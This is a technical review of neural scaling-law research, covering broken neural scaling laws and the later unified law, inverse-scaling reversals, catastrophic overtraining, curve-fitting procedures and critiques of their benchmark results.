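On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On an arithmetic test, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich captured. On a test of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich overestimated the rise, and the S-shaped curve predicted no rise. Wu and Lo show these comparisons as plots, without error scores.

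The forecasts depend heavily on the degree of the polynomial. Degree 7 for the easy group and degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group gave poor forecasts. Degree 3 for the easy group failed on a set of Persian questions, and on MMLU, the degree-5 forecast was poor when the cut-off was slightly earlier. Wu and Lo restricted the easy group to odd degrees and the hard group to even ones partly because they knew that both groups improved past the threshold. They also located the threshold from where accuracy began to rise sharply. Their test therefore used some knowledge of the outcome that a real forecaster would not have had.

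Sorting the questions may create part of the pattern. Suppose mid-sized models become more confident without becoming more accurate. Questions on which they happen to favour the right option will land in the easy group and the others in the hard group, so the two groups' results will diverge. The results will converge again for larger models, whose scores did not affect the sorting. One of the "easiest" MMLU questions is about the approximate share of Americans who supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which suggests that models got it right more by luck than because it was easy. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would help show how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

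Three tasks without a sudden jump in performance did not show the opposing trends. When Wu and Lo measured accuracy instead of probabilities, scores on the hardest questions fell to near zero and stayed there, with no clear U. They interpret the curve for the easy questions as double descent, but that is doubtful because the models mostly see their training text only once or a few times.

### Reversals in recent models

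Smaller models still sometimes beat larger ones on ordinary benchmarks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 openly available models that answer questions about images, from four families with up to 241 billion parameters. They compared every pair of sizes within a family on each category of question, and counted inverse scaling when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Thirteen categories showed inverse scaling in at least three families, including several that involve spatial reasoning across multiple images.

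The recurrence across model families is better evidence than the number of cases. Only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Models within a family also differ in more than size. The largest gap, measured by number of questions, was on a jigsaw task where Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model scored 84% and its 30-billion-parameter model scored 60%, but the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

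Most of the reversals are local. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each of the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller model was ahead in 9 of 666 comparisons. This fits curves that dip and recover better than curves that decline steadily, but noise also produces dips. On one engineering category, the eight InternVL models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%, in order of size. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 29 questions, which would have a standard error of about 9 points. A smoothly broken power law would need three breaks, and therefore twelve constants, to follow every turn in these eight noisy points.

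*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 115 of 1,485 text benchmark problems. The share ranged from 3.9% of a science and mathematics set to 11.3% of a reading test. Selecting problems because larger models did worse on them guarantees a gap between small and large models, so these figures are weak evidence of a stable trend.

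A more systematic decline appears in forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to continue series that grow faster than linearly and may then collapse. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and its forecast quality was −0.62 on simulated epidemics, but +0.61 on series that grew linearly before a similar drop. The more capable models detected exponential growth and extended it further, so the upper end of their forecasts was far too high when the growth stopped. The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not influenza.

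Here the direction of the trend depends on how the forecasts are scored. In a simulated strategy game, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.42 when Merrill and colleagues scored the whole range of each forecast, and +0.45 when they scored yes-or-no questions about the same games. A yes-or-no score only measures whether the forecast is on the right side of one threshold, so it barely penalises an upper estimate that is a million times too high. Context also mattered for COVID-19, where naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but identifying the hyperinflation series made no difference.

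### Longer reasoning and longer training

Performance can also worsen as a model reasons for longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps usually help. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more steps lower accuracy. One task is to work out how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probabilities added to the question. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning.

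Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length either by requesting a certain amount or by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. In the second set-up, on questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. That drop did not appear when they requested longer reasoning, so confusion may have caused the longer answers rather than resulted from them. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning in both set-ups, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

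The old Prize tasks showed little inverse scaling with reasoning length, so a task on which performance worsens with model size need not show the same pattern with longer reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that performance declines with longer reasoning on questions that depend on factual knowledge, and cites other work in which accuracy rises and then falls.

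Longer pretraining can also make a model worse, though only after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. More pretraining always helped before fine-tuning, but afterwards the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one with 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

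In smaller models trained for the purpose, Springer and colleagues found two opposing effects. Pretraining steadily lowered the loss, but it also made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so that the same amount of random noise did more damage. A simple formula for the loss after such a change would be

y = a + b·x^(-p) + g·x^q

where x is the number of pretraining tokens, the second term is what the model has yet to learn, and the third is the damage. This is a one-break BNSL of width 1/(p + q), with its minimum at x = (b·p/(g·q))^(1/(p + q)). Springer and colleagues did not fit this formula, but it behaves as their experiments did: larger changes to the weights raise g and bring the minimum forward. If the damage grows with the square of the change and p + q = 0.5, doubling the change makes the minimum come 16 times sooner. They call the minimum an "inflection point", although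 the curve there changes direction, not the way it bends.

The turning point therefore depends on what happens after pretraining, and later work found that it also depends on the pretraining recipe. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models. At the same fine-tuning loss, smaller update steps preserved more of the models' original abilities. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the usual practice of shrinking the steps towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where the loss rises more sharply in some directions. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger peak steps, or a training method that seeks flatter regions, reduce this sharpness during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in OLMo-7B up to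 3 trillion tokens, so it remains unknown whether the larger model has a turning point.

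## Fitting the curve and testing its extrapolations

A short calculation finds the best plain power law for a set of points, but not the best BNSL, because BNSL's constants can offset one another. For example, a later break with a larger change in exponent can look much like an earlier break with a smaller one. A search for the constants can also settle on a poor curve if it starts from poor values. Caballero and colleagues therefore search in two stages and use part of the data to decide how many breaks to allow.

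### The procedure

1. Set aside the points with the largest x as a test set.
2. Pick a number of breaks, n. Try a grid of values for all 3 + 3n constants and keep the combination with the smallest mean squared log error.
3. Starting from that combination, run nonlinear least squares, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all the constants together to reduce the error.
4. To choose n, hold out the largest few of the remaining points as a validation set. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller points for each candidate n, and keep the n that best predicts the validation points.
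5. If an early, sharp break no longer affects the part of the curve that matters, drop the smallest points. The same validation set can determine where to cut.
6. Fit the chosen version to all the points outside the test set, then score its predictions on the test set.

The grid grows quickly. With ten trial values per constant, one break takes a million combinations and two breaks take a billion.

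The error in steps 2 and 3 differs slightly from RMSLE. For numerical stability, Caballero and colleagues add 1 to every value before taking logarithms, so they minimise the mean of

(log(y + 1) − log(ŷ + 1))²

This changes which mistakes count most. Under the plain difference in logarithms, predicting an error rate of 0.02 when the truth is 0.01 is 35 times as bad as predicting 0.51 when the truth is 0.50. When 1 is added to each value before taking logarithms, it is only about 1.5 times as bad. The fit therefore gives less weight to small error rates than the final score does, and on a falling curve those are the points nearest the region to be predicted.

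If cropping leaves only the last segment of the curve, a BNSL with no breaks is enough, which is M2. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had already found that M2 predicted well when every fitted point came from the final stage of the curve. The natural baseline for BNSL is therefore M2 with the crop chosen on a validation set, but Caballero and colleagues do not report that comparison.

A single validation set can also mislead, since it may contain only two or three noisy points. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, split the data at many points to estimate the likely error of an extrapolation. They sort the training runs by the quantity to be extrapolated, fit the lowest 40%, and record the errors on the rest. Then they move the cut up by 5 percentage points at a time until it passes 85%, and turn the collected errors into a prediction interval. The interval is reliable only if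 the next stretch of the curve is about as hard to predict as the earlier ones.

### More constants than the data can settle

Studies of model size often have too few points for this procedure. Caballero and colleagues used published results for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which came in eight sizes. They fitted a curve to the seven smaller sizes and used it to predict the result for the largest, which was more than ten times the size of the next largest. A one-break curve has six constants, so it can fit seven points closely even if its shape is wrong. Holding out two of the seven points for validation in step 4 would leave five, fewer than the number of constants.

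Noise adds to the problem. Caballero and colleagues found that results generally vary more between seeds when x is model size than when it is, for example, dataset size. They present the GPT-3 plots as cases where the noise was low enough for seven points to suffice, and write that many other tasks would need considerably more. The plots therefore show that a forecast from seven points can succeed, but give little evidence of how often it does. They also acknowledge that organisations able to afford more training runs may get much better forecasts than others.

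### The original benchmark

The main test used the benchmark of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in which x is the size of the training set. Its 72 vision tasks use six image networks of three types, pretrained on subsets of a 300-million-image collection. Each network then learns to classify images from four datasets, using 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. The 20 language tasks comprise ten from BIG-Bench, one for each of five language models and one for each of five translation models.

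BNSL had the lowest RMSLE on 69.44% of the vision tasks (50 of 72) and 75% of the language tasks (15 of 20). The runners-up were M4 on vision, with 13.89%, and M1 and M3 on language, with 10% each. Broken down by dataset, the published scores give a more varied picture:

| Tasks | BNSL best | Median RMSLE, M2 | Median RMSLE, M4 | Median RMSLE, BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds 200 | 16 of 18 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
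| ImageNet | 15 of 18 | 0.092 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 of 18 | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Caltech101 | 8 of 18 | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| BIG-Bench | 7 of 10 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Language modelling | 3 of 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Translation | 5 of 5 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

The advantage is clearest on ImageNet, where BNSL's typical error is about 0.5%, compared with 1.5% for M4 and almost 10% for M2. M1 and M2 have identical scores on 17 of the 18 ImageNet tasks, so M2's extra constant, the limiting value, must have come out at or very near zero. This is expected if the curves were still getting steeper, a shape that both M4 and BNSL can follow.

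Elsewhere, many of the wins are narrow. On one CIFAR-100 task, BNSL's error was 0.0170 and M4's was 0.0176. Three of the five translation wins are by about 0.001, and each translation score comes from a single held-out point. For language modelling, every formula with a limiting value is within 0.5% of the truth, so the choice among them hardly matters. Counting first places hides these small differences. For example, M4 has no wins on language, but its median error on BIG-Bench is only slightly higher than BNSL's.

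The 72 vision tasks are also far from independent, since they reuse the same six pretrained networks. If one formula suits a network's curve, it may score best on several tasks at once. The scores for M1 to M4 came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in how the two groups fitted their curves.

BNSL's clearest losses are on Caltech101 with MLP mixers, image networks built from simple fully connected layers, where it lost on five of the six tasks. With 25 examples per class, its RMSLE for the smaller mixer was 0.193, compared with 0.083 for a plain power law, or typical errors of about 21% and 9%. It also scored worst of the five formulas on a BIG-Bench unit-conversion task, with 0.0107 against 0.0015 for M3.

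Caballero and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts on Caltech101 and BIG-Bench to fitted points that end near or before a break, with too few points to tell a break from noise. They reached this explanation by looking at plots that included the held-out points. Someone making a real forecast would see only the fitted points and might have no warning that the forecast was bad.

Nearly all of the paper's roughly thirty further sets of examples, from robotics to molecules, are plots without error scores or competing formulas. One exception compares BNSL with the version of M3 that shifts x, with training compute on the x-axis. For image classifiers that learned ImageNet from ten examples per class, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.0088 and M3 had 0.0147. For fully fine-tuned classifiers, the scores were 0.0054 and 0.0057, a difference much smaller than the stated uncertainty of about 0.0035.

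### What a visible break can test

Most of the plots cover the region around a single break, which the fit locates from the points at smaller scales. As with the double-descent curves, the held-out points test how well the formula continues the curve, not whether it could have predicted the break.

This is still a real test when the break is wide. Suppose the largest fitted point is at twice the break location. For a width of 0.1, more than 99% of the change in slope has already happened by that point, so the forecast mostly extends a straight line. For a width of 1, only 67% has happened, and the forecast relies on the formula for the rest, which a straight line through the last few points would miss. If the held-out points follow the predicted curve, they support the assumption that the slope changes along a logistic curve.

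How far the curve is extrapolated matters as much as the break. If the average slope over the predicted range is wrong by 0.02, the excess loss y − a is wrong by about 1.4% after a doubling of x, 4.7% after a tenfold increase and 26% after a 100,000-fold increase. Most benchmark forecasts reach only about twice the largest fitted x, so a moderately wrong exponent changes them little. Caballero and colleagues also show forecasts beyond a factor of ten, including for MLP mixers on ImageNet, and these need a more accurate exponent.

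In some of their examples, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break. They point out that a single point cannot determine the final segment, so an accurate forecast must be using information from before the break. That is true, but the earlier points may contain little of this information. Unless the break is wide enough to bend the curve at those points too, the one point beyond it is the only evidence for the change in exponent, the location and the width. Many combinations of these values would fit that point, and the forecast would depend on which one the search procedure found.

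### A forecast over a factor of 100,000

The longest extrapolation uses a plot from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Each point is a separate training run, x is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and y is the bits per word that the model needs to encode OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to runs with less than 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute and report that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's bits per word.

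An extrapolation this long would normally expose a small error in the exponent. If the slope had changed by 0.02 just beyond the fitted runs, the predicted excess loss would have been off by roughly a quarter, though the error in y would have been smaller because y includes the limiting value. The result is therefore good evidence that this loss kept scaling regularly over five orders of magnitude.

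The plot is much weaker evidence for BNSL. It has one held-out point, no error score and no M2 curve for comparison, so it cannot show that a break was needed. The paper calls this downstream performance, but bits per word is a prediction loss, the kind of measure on which simple power laws already do well. The plot does not test whether BNSL can predict the share of coding problems solved over the same range. GPT-4's result was also public before the fit, so this was not a true forecast.

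### A bend without a break

Later studies tested BNSL on data that its inventors had not selected. *RoboJEPA*, an October 2026 study of models that predict what a robot will see, compared BNSL with M2, a second-order power law and the unified neural scaling law (UNSL), which extends BNSL to several inputs. According to its appendix, it fitted each formula to 47 checkpoints of networks with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then tested the fit on 33 checkpoints of networks with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted loss.

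| Formula | Fitted constants | Real-robot data | Simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| BNSL, one break | 6 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| UNSL, one break | 19 | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The winner, the second-order power law, lets the exponent change steadily with compute C:

L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

Here E is the limiting value and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Taking logarithms gives

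ln(L − E) = ln A + α·ln C − γ·(ln C)²

On logarithmic axes, the excess loss is therefore a parabola with slope α − 2γ·ln C. On the real-robot data, the fitted slope goes from −0.14 at the smallest compute, 2 × 10^19 operations, to −0.53 at the largest, 9.5 × 10^22. The curve steepens at a constant rate, by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, so it has no distinct break.

BNSL has to imitate this with a break, and the two fits put it in very different places. On the real-robot data, the break is at 3.15 × 10^19 operations, close to the bottom of the measured range. On the simulated data, from the same networks, it is at 2.60 × 10^36, more than ten trillion times the compute of the largest run. The fitted change in exponent there is about 25,000. Nobody should read these numbers as a prediction about training at 10^36 operations. When C is far below d, the break factor is almost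 exactly

e^(−c1·f·(C/d)^(1/f))

With the fitted constants, this falls from 0.78 to 0.02 over the study's range of compute. The fitted break is very wide, and the gradual bend in the data is only its beginning, far from the break location. The forecasts are good, with about half the error of M2, but the break location no longer has its usual meaning.

The second-order law also behaves oddly outside the data. Below about 10^18 operations, only about 20 times less compute than the smallest run used, the parabola turns over and the predicted loss rises with compute. At high compute, the exponent grows without limit. The law is a convenient description over a few orders of magnitude, but it cannot be the true form of the whole curve.

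Its lead over BNSL is also less certain than the table suggests. *RoboJEPA* chose its scaling law by comparing errors on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter networks, which left no unused data to confirm the choice. It also reports no uncertainty for those errors. Its main text describes fitting only the best result at each level of compute, but its appendix describes fitting all 47 checkpoints. These are different fits, because a curve through the best results should lie below the average checkpoint.

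All four formulas predict the real-robot loss to within about 1%, but they can give different estimates of how far the loss would fall with more compute. On the simulated data, the limiting loss is 0.075 under M2, 0.171 under the second-order law, and about 0.17 under BNSL. The second-order fit gives a loss of about 0.183 at the largest compute. Further scaling could remove more than half of that loss if M2's limit is correct, but only about 7% if the second-order law's limit is.

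Even that limit applied only to one training recipe. The fitted limit fell when the researchers changed the final phase of training to have the networks predict ten steps ahead instead of two and added higher-resolution images. A smooth loss curve also predicted some of the robots' abilities poorly. In a task that required pushing an object towards a target, no network succeeded until training compute reached about 10^22 operations.

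### From loss to accuracy

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, from January 2026, used BNSL to convert a language model's average validation loss into its accuracy on a task. For each task, the study fitted a one-break curve to results from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. In these fits, y was the error rate and x was a constant divided by the loss, so that x grew as the model improved. The study then applied each curve to new runs, some of which had different random seeds, training data or architectures.

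The main comparison was with a logistic curve, which has four constants, two fewer than BNSL. Both formulas used the true loss at every future checkpoint rather than a forecast. Across ten benchmarks, with the many MMLU tasks counted as one, the logistic curve had the lower error on six and BNSL on four. Their average errors were almost the same, at 3.56 percentage points for the logistic curve and 3.53 for BNSL. BNSL did better on HellaSwag (2.9 points against 4.0), which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and worse on ARC-Easy (6.5 against 5.0), a set of school science questions.

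The study trained a neural network on thousands of accuracy curves, and its average error on the same benchmarks was 1.8 points. The network was given the first 20% of each new run's accuracies and the losses on individual tokens. A version given only the accuracies did nearly as well, at 2.1 points. Most of the network's advantage over the two formulas therefore came from having the early accuracies of each run and using them more flexibly.

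BNSL did not use those early accuracies. A single curve from loss to accuracy predicts the same accuracy for any two models with the same loss, even if one was trained on data better suited to the task, and adding breaks cannot change this. The errors of both BNSL and the logistic curve were about four times as high on model families unlike those used for fitting as on new seeds of the models used for fitting. The study is strong evidence against reusing one fitted curve across model families, but it did not test the usual procedure of fitting BNSL to the early part of a curve and extending it.

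### One input standing in for several

The same difficulty arises when a study varies model size, dataset size and training length together. Standard BNSL takes one input, so x must be either one of these quantities or a single number that combines several, such as compute. A model with 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens uses roughly the same compute as one with a billion parameters trained on 1 billion tokens. If x is compute, BNSL must predict the same loss for both.

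Bryant and Liu make this criticism and propose a formula with separate terms:

L = E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of different training examples and T the total number seen, counting repeats. L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, in which a large model learns peculiarities of a small dataset. The outer part is M4 with its extra exponent set to 1 and h in place of the single power law.

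They compared formulas on four sets of their own experiments and five published collections of language-model runs. In one test, they held out the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute. For four of the nine datasets, the table gives the median root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) over 200 resamplings of the training runs.

| Formula | CIFAR-100 images | TinyStories text | Chinchilla runs | Farseer runs |
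|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, one input | 0.125 | 0.331 | 0.067 | 0.104 |
| BNSL, two breaks | 0.138 | 0.336 | 0.067 | 0.104 |
| Power laws in parameters and data | 0.156 | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Bryant and Liu's formula | 0.083 | 0.183 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

M4 tied with or beat BNSL on all nine datasets in this test, though often narrowly. When the runs with the most data were held out instead, BNSL beat M4 on two of the nine. BNSL's extra constants also made some forecasts less stable. On one collection of language models, the 95% range of its error was 0.070 to 0.304, compared with 0.071 to 0.183 for M4.

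The errors on the fitted runs show why more breaks did not help. Adding a second break left BNSL's median error unchanged to three decimal places on every dataset. Its errors are almost identical to M4's with dataset size as the input, which suggests that BNSL was effectively using dataset size too. If so, most of the remaining error came from differences in model size that neither formula could account for. On the Farseer runs, BNSL's error was 0.060 even on the data used for fitting, compared with 0.003 for the formula with separate terms.

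This comparison is therefore weak evidence about BNSL on a curve where only one quantity changes. It also largely lacked the curve shapes for which BNSL has the clearest advantage. Bryant and Liu record the lowest validation loss reached during each run, which tends to suppress double descent, and their own formula cannot produce a double-descent peak.

Their formula does have an advantage when the location of a turning point depends on another input. With unlimited training on a fixed dataset, the loss is lowest at

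N* = (α·a·D^δ/(γ·c))^(1/(α + γ))

and larger models do worse. With their fitted exponents, ten times as much data makes the best model about 2.4 times as large for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 38 times as large for CIFAR-100. A BNSL fitted to loss against model size could represent the same turn, but its break location would be a fixed number, valid for one dataset size and in need of a new fit for every other.

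## Several inputs varying at once

The standard formula for language-model pretraining already has a break that moves. With N parameters and D training tokens, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Suppose D stays fixed while N grows. The excess loss L − E falls as a power law in N until A/N^α has shrunk to the size of B/D^β, and then it levels off. The bend is centred at

N = (A/B)^(1/α)·D^(β/α)

If the exponents are equal, ten times as much data moves the break to a model ten times as large. If D grows in proportion to N, the two terms shrink together and there is no break. A plot of excess loss against N can therefore show a break or a straight line, depending on how D changes with N, and a BNSL fitted to one of these plots is wrong for the other.

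Caballero and colleagues designed UNSL, published in May 2026, for cases where several inputs vary at once. These inputs can include model size, dataset size, training steps and hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenters choose, such as the learning rate (the size of each update). UNSL starts from a version of BNSL whose breaks depend on several inputs.

### Breaks as lines and surfaces

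For two inputs and one break, the multivariate BNSL is

K = b·N^(-p0)·D^(-q0)·(1 + (N^p·D^q/d)^(1/φ))^(-φ)

The exponents before the break are p0 and q0. When φ is positive, the break adds p to p0 and q to q0. The break lies where N^p·D^q = d, or p·ln N + q·ln D = ln d, which is a straight line when ln D is plotted against ln N. With three inputs, the line becomes a plane. Caballero and colleagues call the break a hyperbreak in the general case. If D is fixed, K is an ordinary one-break curve in N. Its width is φ/p and its exponent changes by p, so φ is the width multiplied by the change in exponent.

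The constants p and q set both the change in slope and the direction of the break line. On logarithmic axes, the surface consists of flat sheets, and two sheets can meet only where their heights are equal, so the difference between their slopes fixes the direction of the line where they meet. Multiplying D by ten therefore multiplies the value of N at the break by 10^(-q/p).

For example, let b = 1, p0 = q0 = 0, p = 0.4, q = 0.2, φ = 0.1 and d = 10^2.8, or about 631. K then starts at 1 and falls beyond the break.

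| N | K at D = 10^4 | K at D = 10^6 | K at D = 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.398 |
| 100,000 | 0.933 | 0.398 | 0.158 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.398 | 0.158 | 0.063 |

Each column is the same curve, shifted by one row. With a hundred times as much data, the drop begins at a model one-tenth the size. Models of up to 10,000 parameters would give a flat line when trained on 10^4 examples, but a curve extending well past the break when trained on 10^8.

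If the two inputs grow together, with D = 100·N, the break is again at N = 10,000, but the exponent in N changes by 0.6 instead of 0.4, and 80% of that change happens over a twofold increase in N instead of a threefold one. The break's location, change in exponent and width all depend on how the two inputs vary together.

### Floors, ceilings and opposing terms

K keeps falling as N grows, even if D is tiny. Real networks run out of data, so UNSL adds a term for each input that can hold performance back:

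R = K(N, D) + K(N) + K(D)

Each K has its own constants. K(D) is the loss that remains when data is the bottleneck, however large the model. Without K(N, D) and without breaks, R is the two-term sum of the standard formula. Adding the bottleneck term 2·D^(-0.25) to the example gives the curve in N a second bend:

| D | Drop begins near N = | Curve levels off near N = | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 100,000 | 5.6 million | 0.200 |
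| 10^6 | 10,000 | 9.9 million | 0.063 |
| 10^8 | 1,000 | 18 million | 0.020 |

More data makes the drop come earlier and the flattening later.

UNSL also limits how bad performance can get. It replaces R with 1/(1/R + 1/a), which stays close to the smaller of R and a. With a = 0.75, the error of random guessing among four options, R = 10 gives 0.70 and R = 0.01 gives 0.0099. When R is a power law in one input, this expression is M4 with α = 1 and a limiting value of zero.

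A badly set hyperparameter gets a term that works against learning. Let R′ be another copy of R that shrinks as the learning rate grows. Its reciprocal form, 1/(R′ + 1/a′), then grows with the learning rate until it reaches a′. Adding the two parts gives

Q = 1/(1/R + 1/a) + 1/(R′ + 1/a′)

As the learning rate rises, the first part falls and the second rises, so an intermediate learning rate is best. That rate can shift with model size or training length, because those inputs appear in both parts.

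Overfitting has the same reciprocal form, O = 1/(Q′ + 1/a1), where Q′ is a complete second copy of Q. The copy includes its own hyperparameter term because a learning rate that prevents a network from learning also prevents it from overfitting. O is negligible when training uses each example only once. The whole formula is

y = a0 + 1/(1/(Q + O) + 1/a2)

where a0 is the limiting value and a2 is a ceiling that comes from the performance measure. For an error rate a2 is finite. For cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss, it is infinite and drops out.

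The formula contains four copies of R. With two inputs and one break in every K, each copy has 17 constants, so the formula has 75 including the seven limits. With three inputs, each copy has 24 constants, and the total for a cross-entropy loss is 102.

### Are reversals always sums of power laws?

In a two-term sum, the change in exponent sets the width of the break. Caballero and colleagues report that every reversal they observed seems to have this tied width, as do transitions into or out of a flat stretch, such as the approach to a floor. They say other breaks need a free width. UNSL follows this division, with sums and reciprocals handling reversals and flat stretches, while φ is free inside each K. A tied width corresponds to φ = 1 or φ = −1.

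Their evidence for free widths comes from sparse parity, a task in which a network sees 40 bits and must work out whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd. They fitted a one-break formula with a ceiling twice, once with φ free and once with φ = 1. The fit with φ free followed both the fitted and the held-out points, but the fit with φ = 1 visibly missed part of the range. This evidence covers only one task and is shown as plots without error scores, but one clear counterexample is enough to reject a universal rule that φ = 1.

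The case for tied widths at reversals is weaker. Caballero and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST-1D, a simplified digit-recognition dataset, while varying the learning rate, the spread of the initial weights and the number of steps. They compared UNSL with a simpler version that has floors but no ceilings or opposing terms, and gave both the same number of constants. UNSL's RMSLE was 0.035 on the fitted points and 0.051 on the held-out points, compared with 0.038 and 0.081 for the simpler version. But the two differ in both ceilings and opposing terms, so the simpler version's larger error need not come from the width of the reversal. A direct test would free only that width in UNSL, but the paper does not report one.

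A sum of two power laws is finite at every positive x, but the double-descent peak in linear regression is infinite. Linear regression is therefore a counterexample if "always" is meant literally.

There is also evidence against the rule for flat stretches. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the standard two-term sum to a fitted power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With D fixed, this formula gives a one-break curve in N with width 1/α and an exponent that changes by α·k. The width times the change in exponent is therefore k, whereas a plain sum requires it to be 1. In estimates from 404 language-model runs, more data generally made extra parameters more valuable, which in this formula means that k is below 1 and the curve levels off more sharply than a plain sum allows. UNSL could produce a similar curve through K(N, D), so the result counts against the stated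 rule more than against UNSL's ability to fit the data.

### The benchmark

The vision benchmark has 23 few-example classification tasks using bird, car or ImageNet pictures, like those in the original BNSL benchmark. Dataset size and the number of training steps vary in 21 of them, and model size also varies in the other two. The nine language tasks include pretraining loss, predicting the last word of a passage and common-sense questions.

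Caballero and colleagues compared UNSL with three reduced versions of it:

- A1 is the multivariate BNSL alone, without a limiting value.
- A2 adds the limiting value and the bottleneck terms.
- A3 adds the ceilings and the hyperparameter term, so it lacks only the overfitting term.

They also tested two formulas from other groups, the standard two-term law and a 2023 extension of it by Muennighoff and colleagues that discounts repeated data. UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of the 23 vision tasks (60.87%) and 8 of the 9 language tasks (88.89%). The table summarises the published RMSLE scores. Its second column shows the standard law's score in the fifth row and the extension's scores in the other rows.

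| Tests | Other group's formula | A1 | A2 | A3 | UNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, two inputs, median of 21 | 0.391 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Vision, two inputs, worst of 21 | 1.05 | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Birds, three inputs | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| ImageNet, three inputs | 0.254 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Language, two inputs, median of 8 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.018 | same as UNSL | 0.012 |
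| Language, three inputs | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

On a typical two-input vision task, UNSL is only slightly ahead of A2 and A3. Six of its 14 vision wins are by less than the stated uncertainty of its own score, and on eight other tasks at least one reduced version beat it by more than that. UNSL mainly avoids the very poor forecasts that the simpler versions sometimes make. Its lead is also larger when three inputs vary. (The published table has at least one probable copying error, since two different networks have identical scores under two of the formulas.)

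The large margin over the other groups' formulas on vision means little. Those formulas have no upper limit, so they fit poorly when error rates start near 95% and stay there for a while. They were designed for language-model loss, and the margin on language is much smaller.

The language percentage also needs a qualification. In the eight two-input tasks, training makes only one pass through the data, so the overfitting term drops out and UNSL is identical to A3. Only the three-input task, which uses runs with repeated text, tests the full formula against A3, and there UNSL roughly halves the error.

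The published code extrapolates only a short distance, as the original BNSL benchmark does. It holds out every point where any input is at least half its maximum. For one ImageNet task, the furthest forecast is at about twice the largest number of steps and three times the largest dataset used for fitting.

### Equal expressivity, unequal forecasts

A1, A2, A3 and UNSL can all approximate the same surfaces if they have enough breaks. The proof uses the logarithm of A1, which is a sum of straight-line terms and one softplus term per break. This sum is a neural network with a single hidden layer and one hidden unit per break. By a standard theorem, such a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range if it has enough units. A1 can therefore approximate UNSL as closely as desired. The other forms are at least as flexible as A1, because each reduces to it when some of its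 constants take special values.

Caballero and colleagues conclude that UNSL's better forecasts must come from its built-in structure. This is plausible because a flexible formula can fit a floor within the measured range by using a well-placed break, but its predicted curve may start falling again beyond that range, whereas UNSL has a term that keeps the floor in place.

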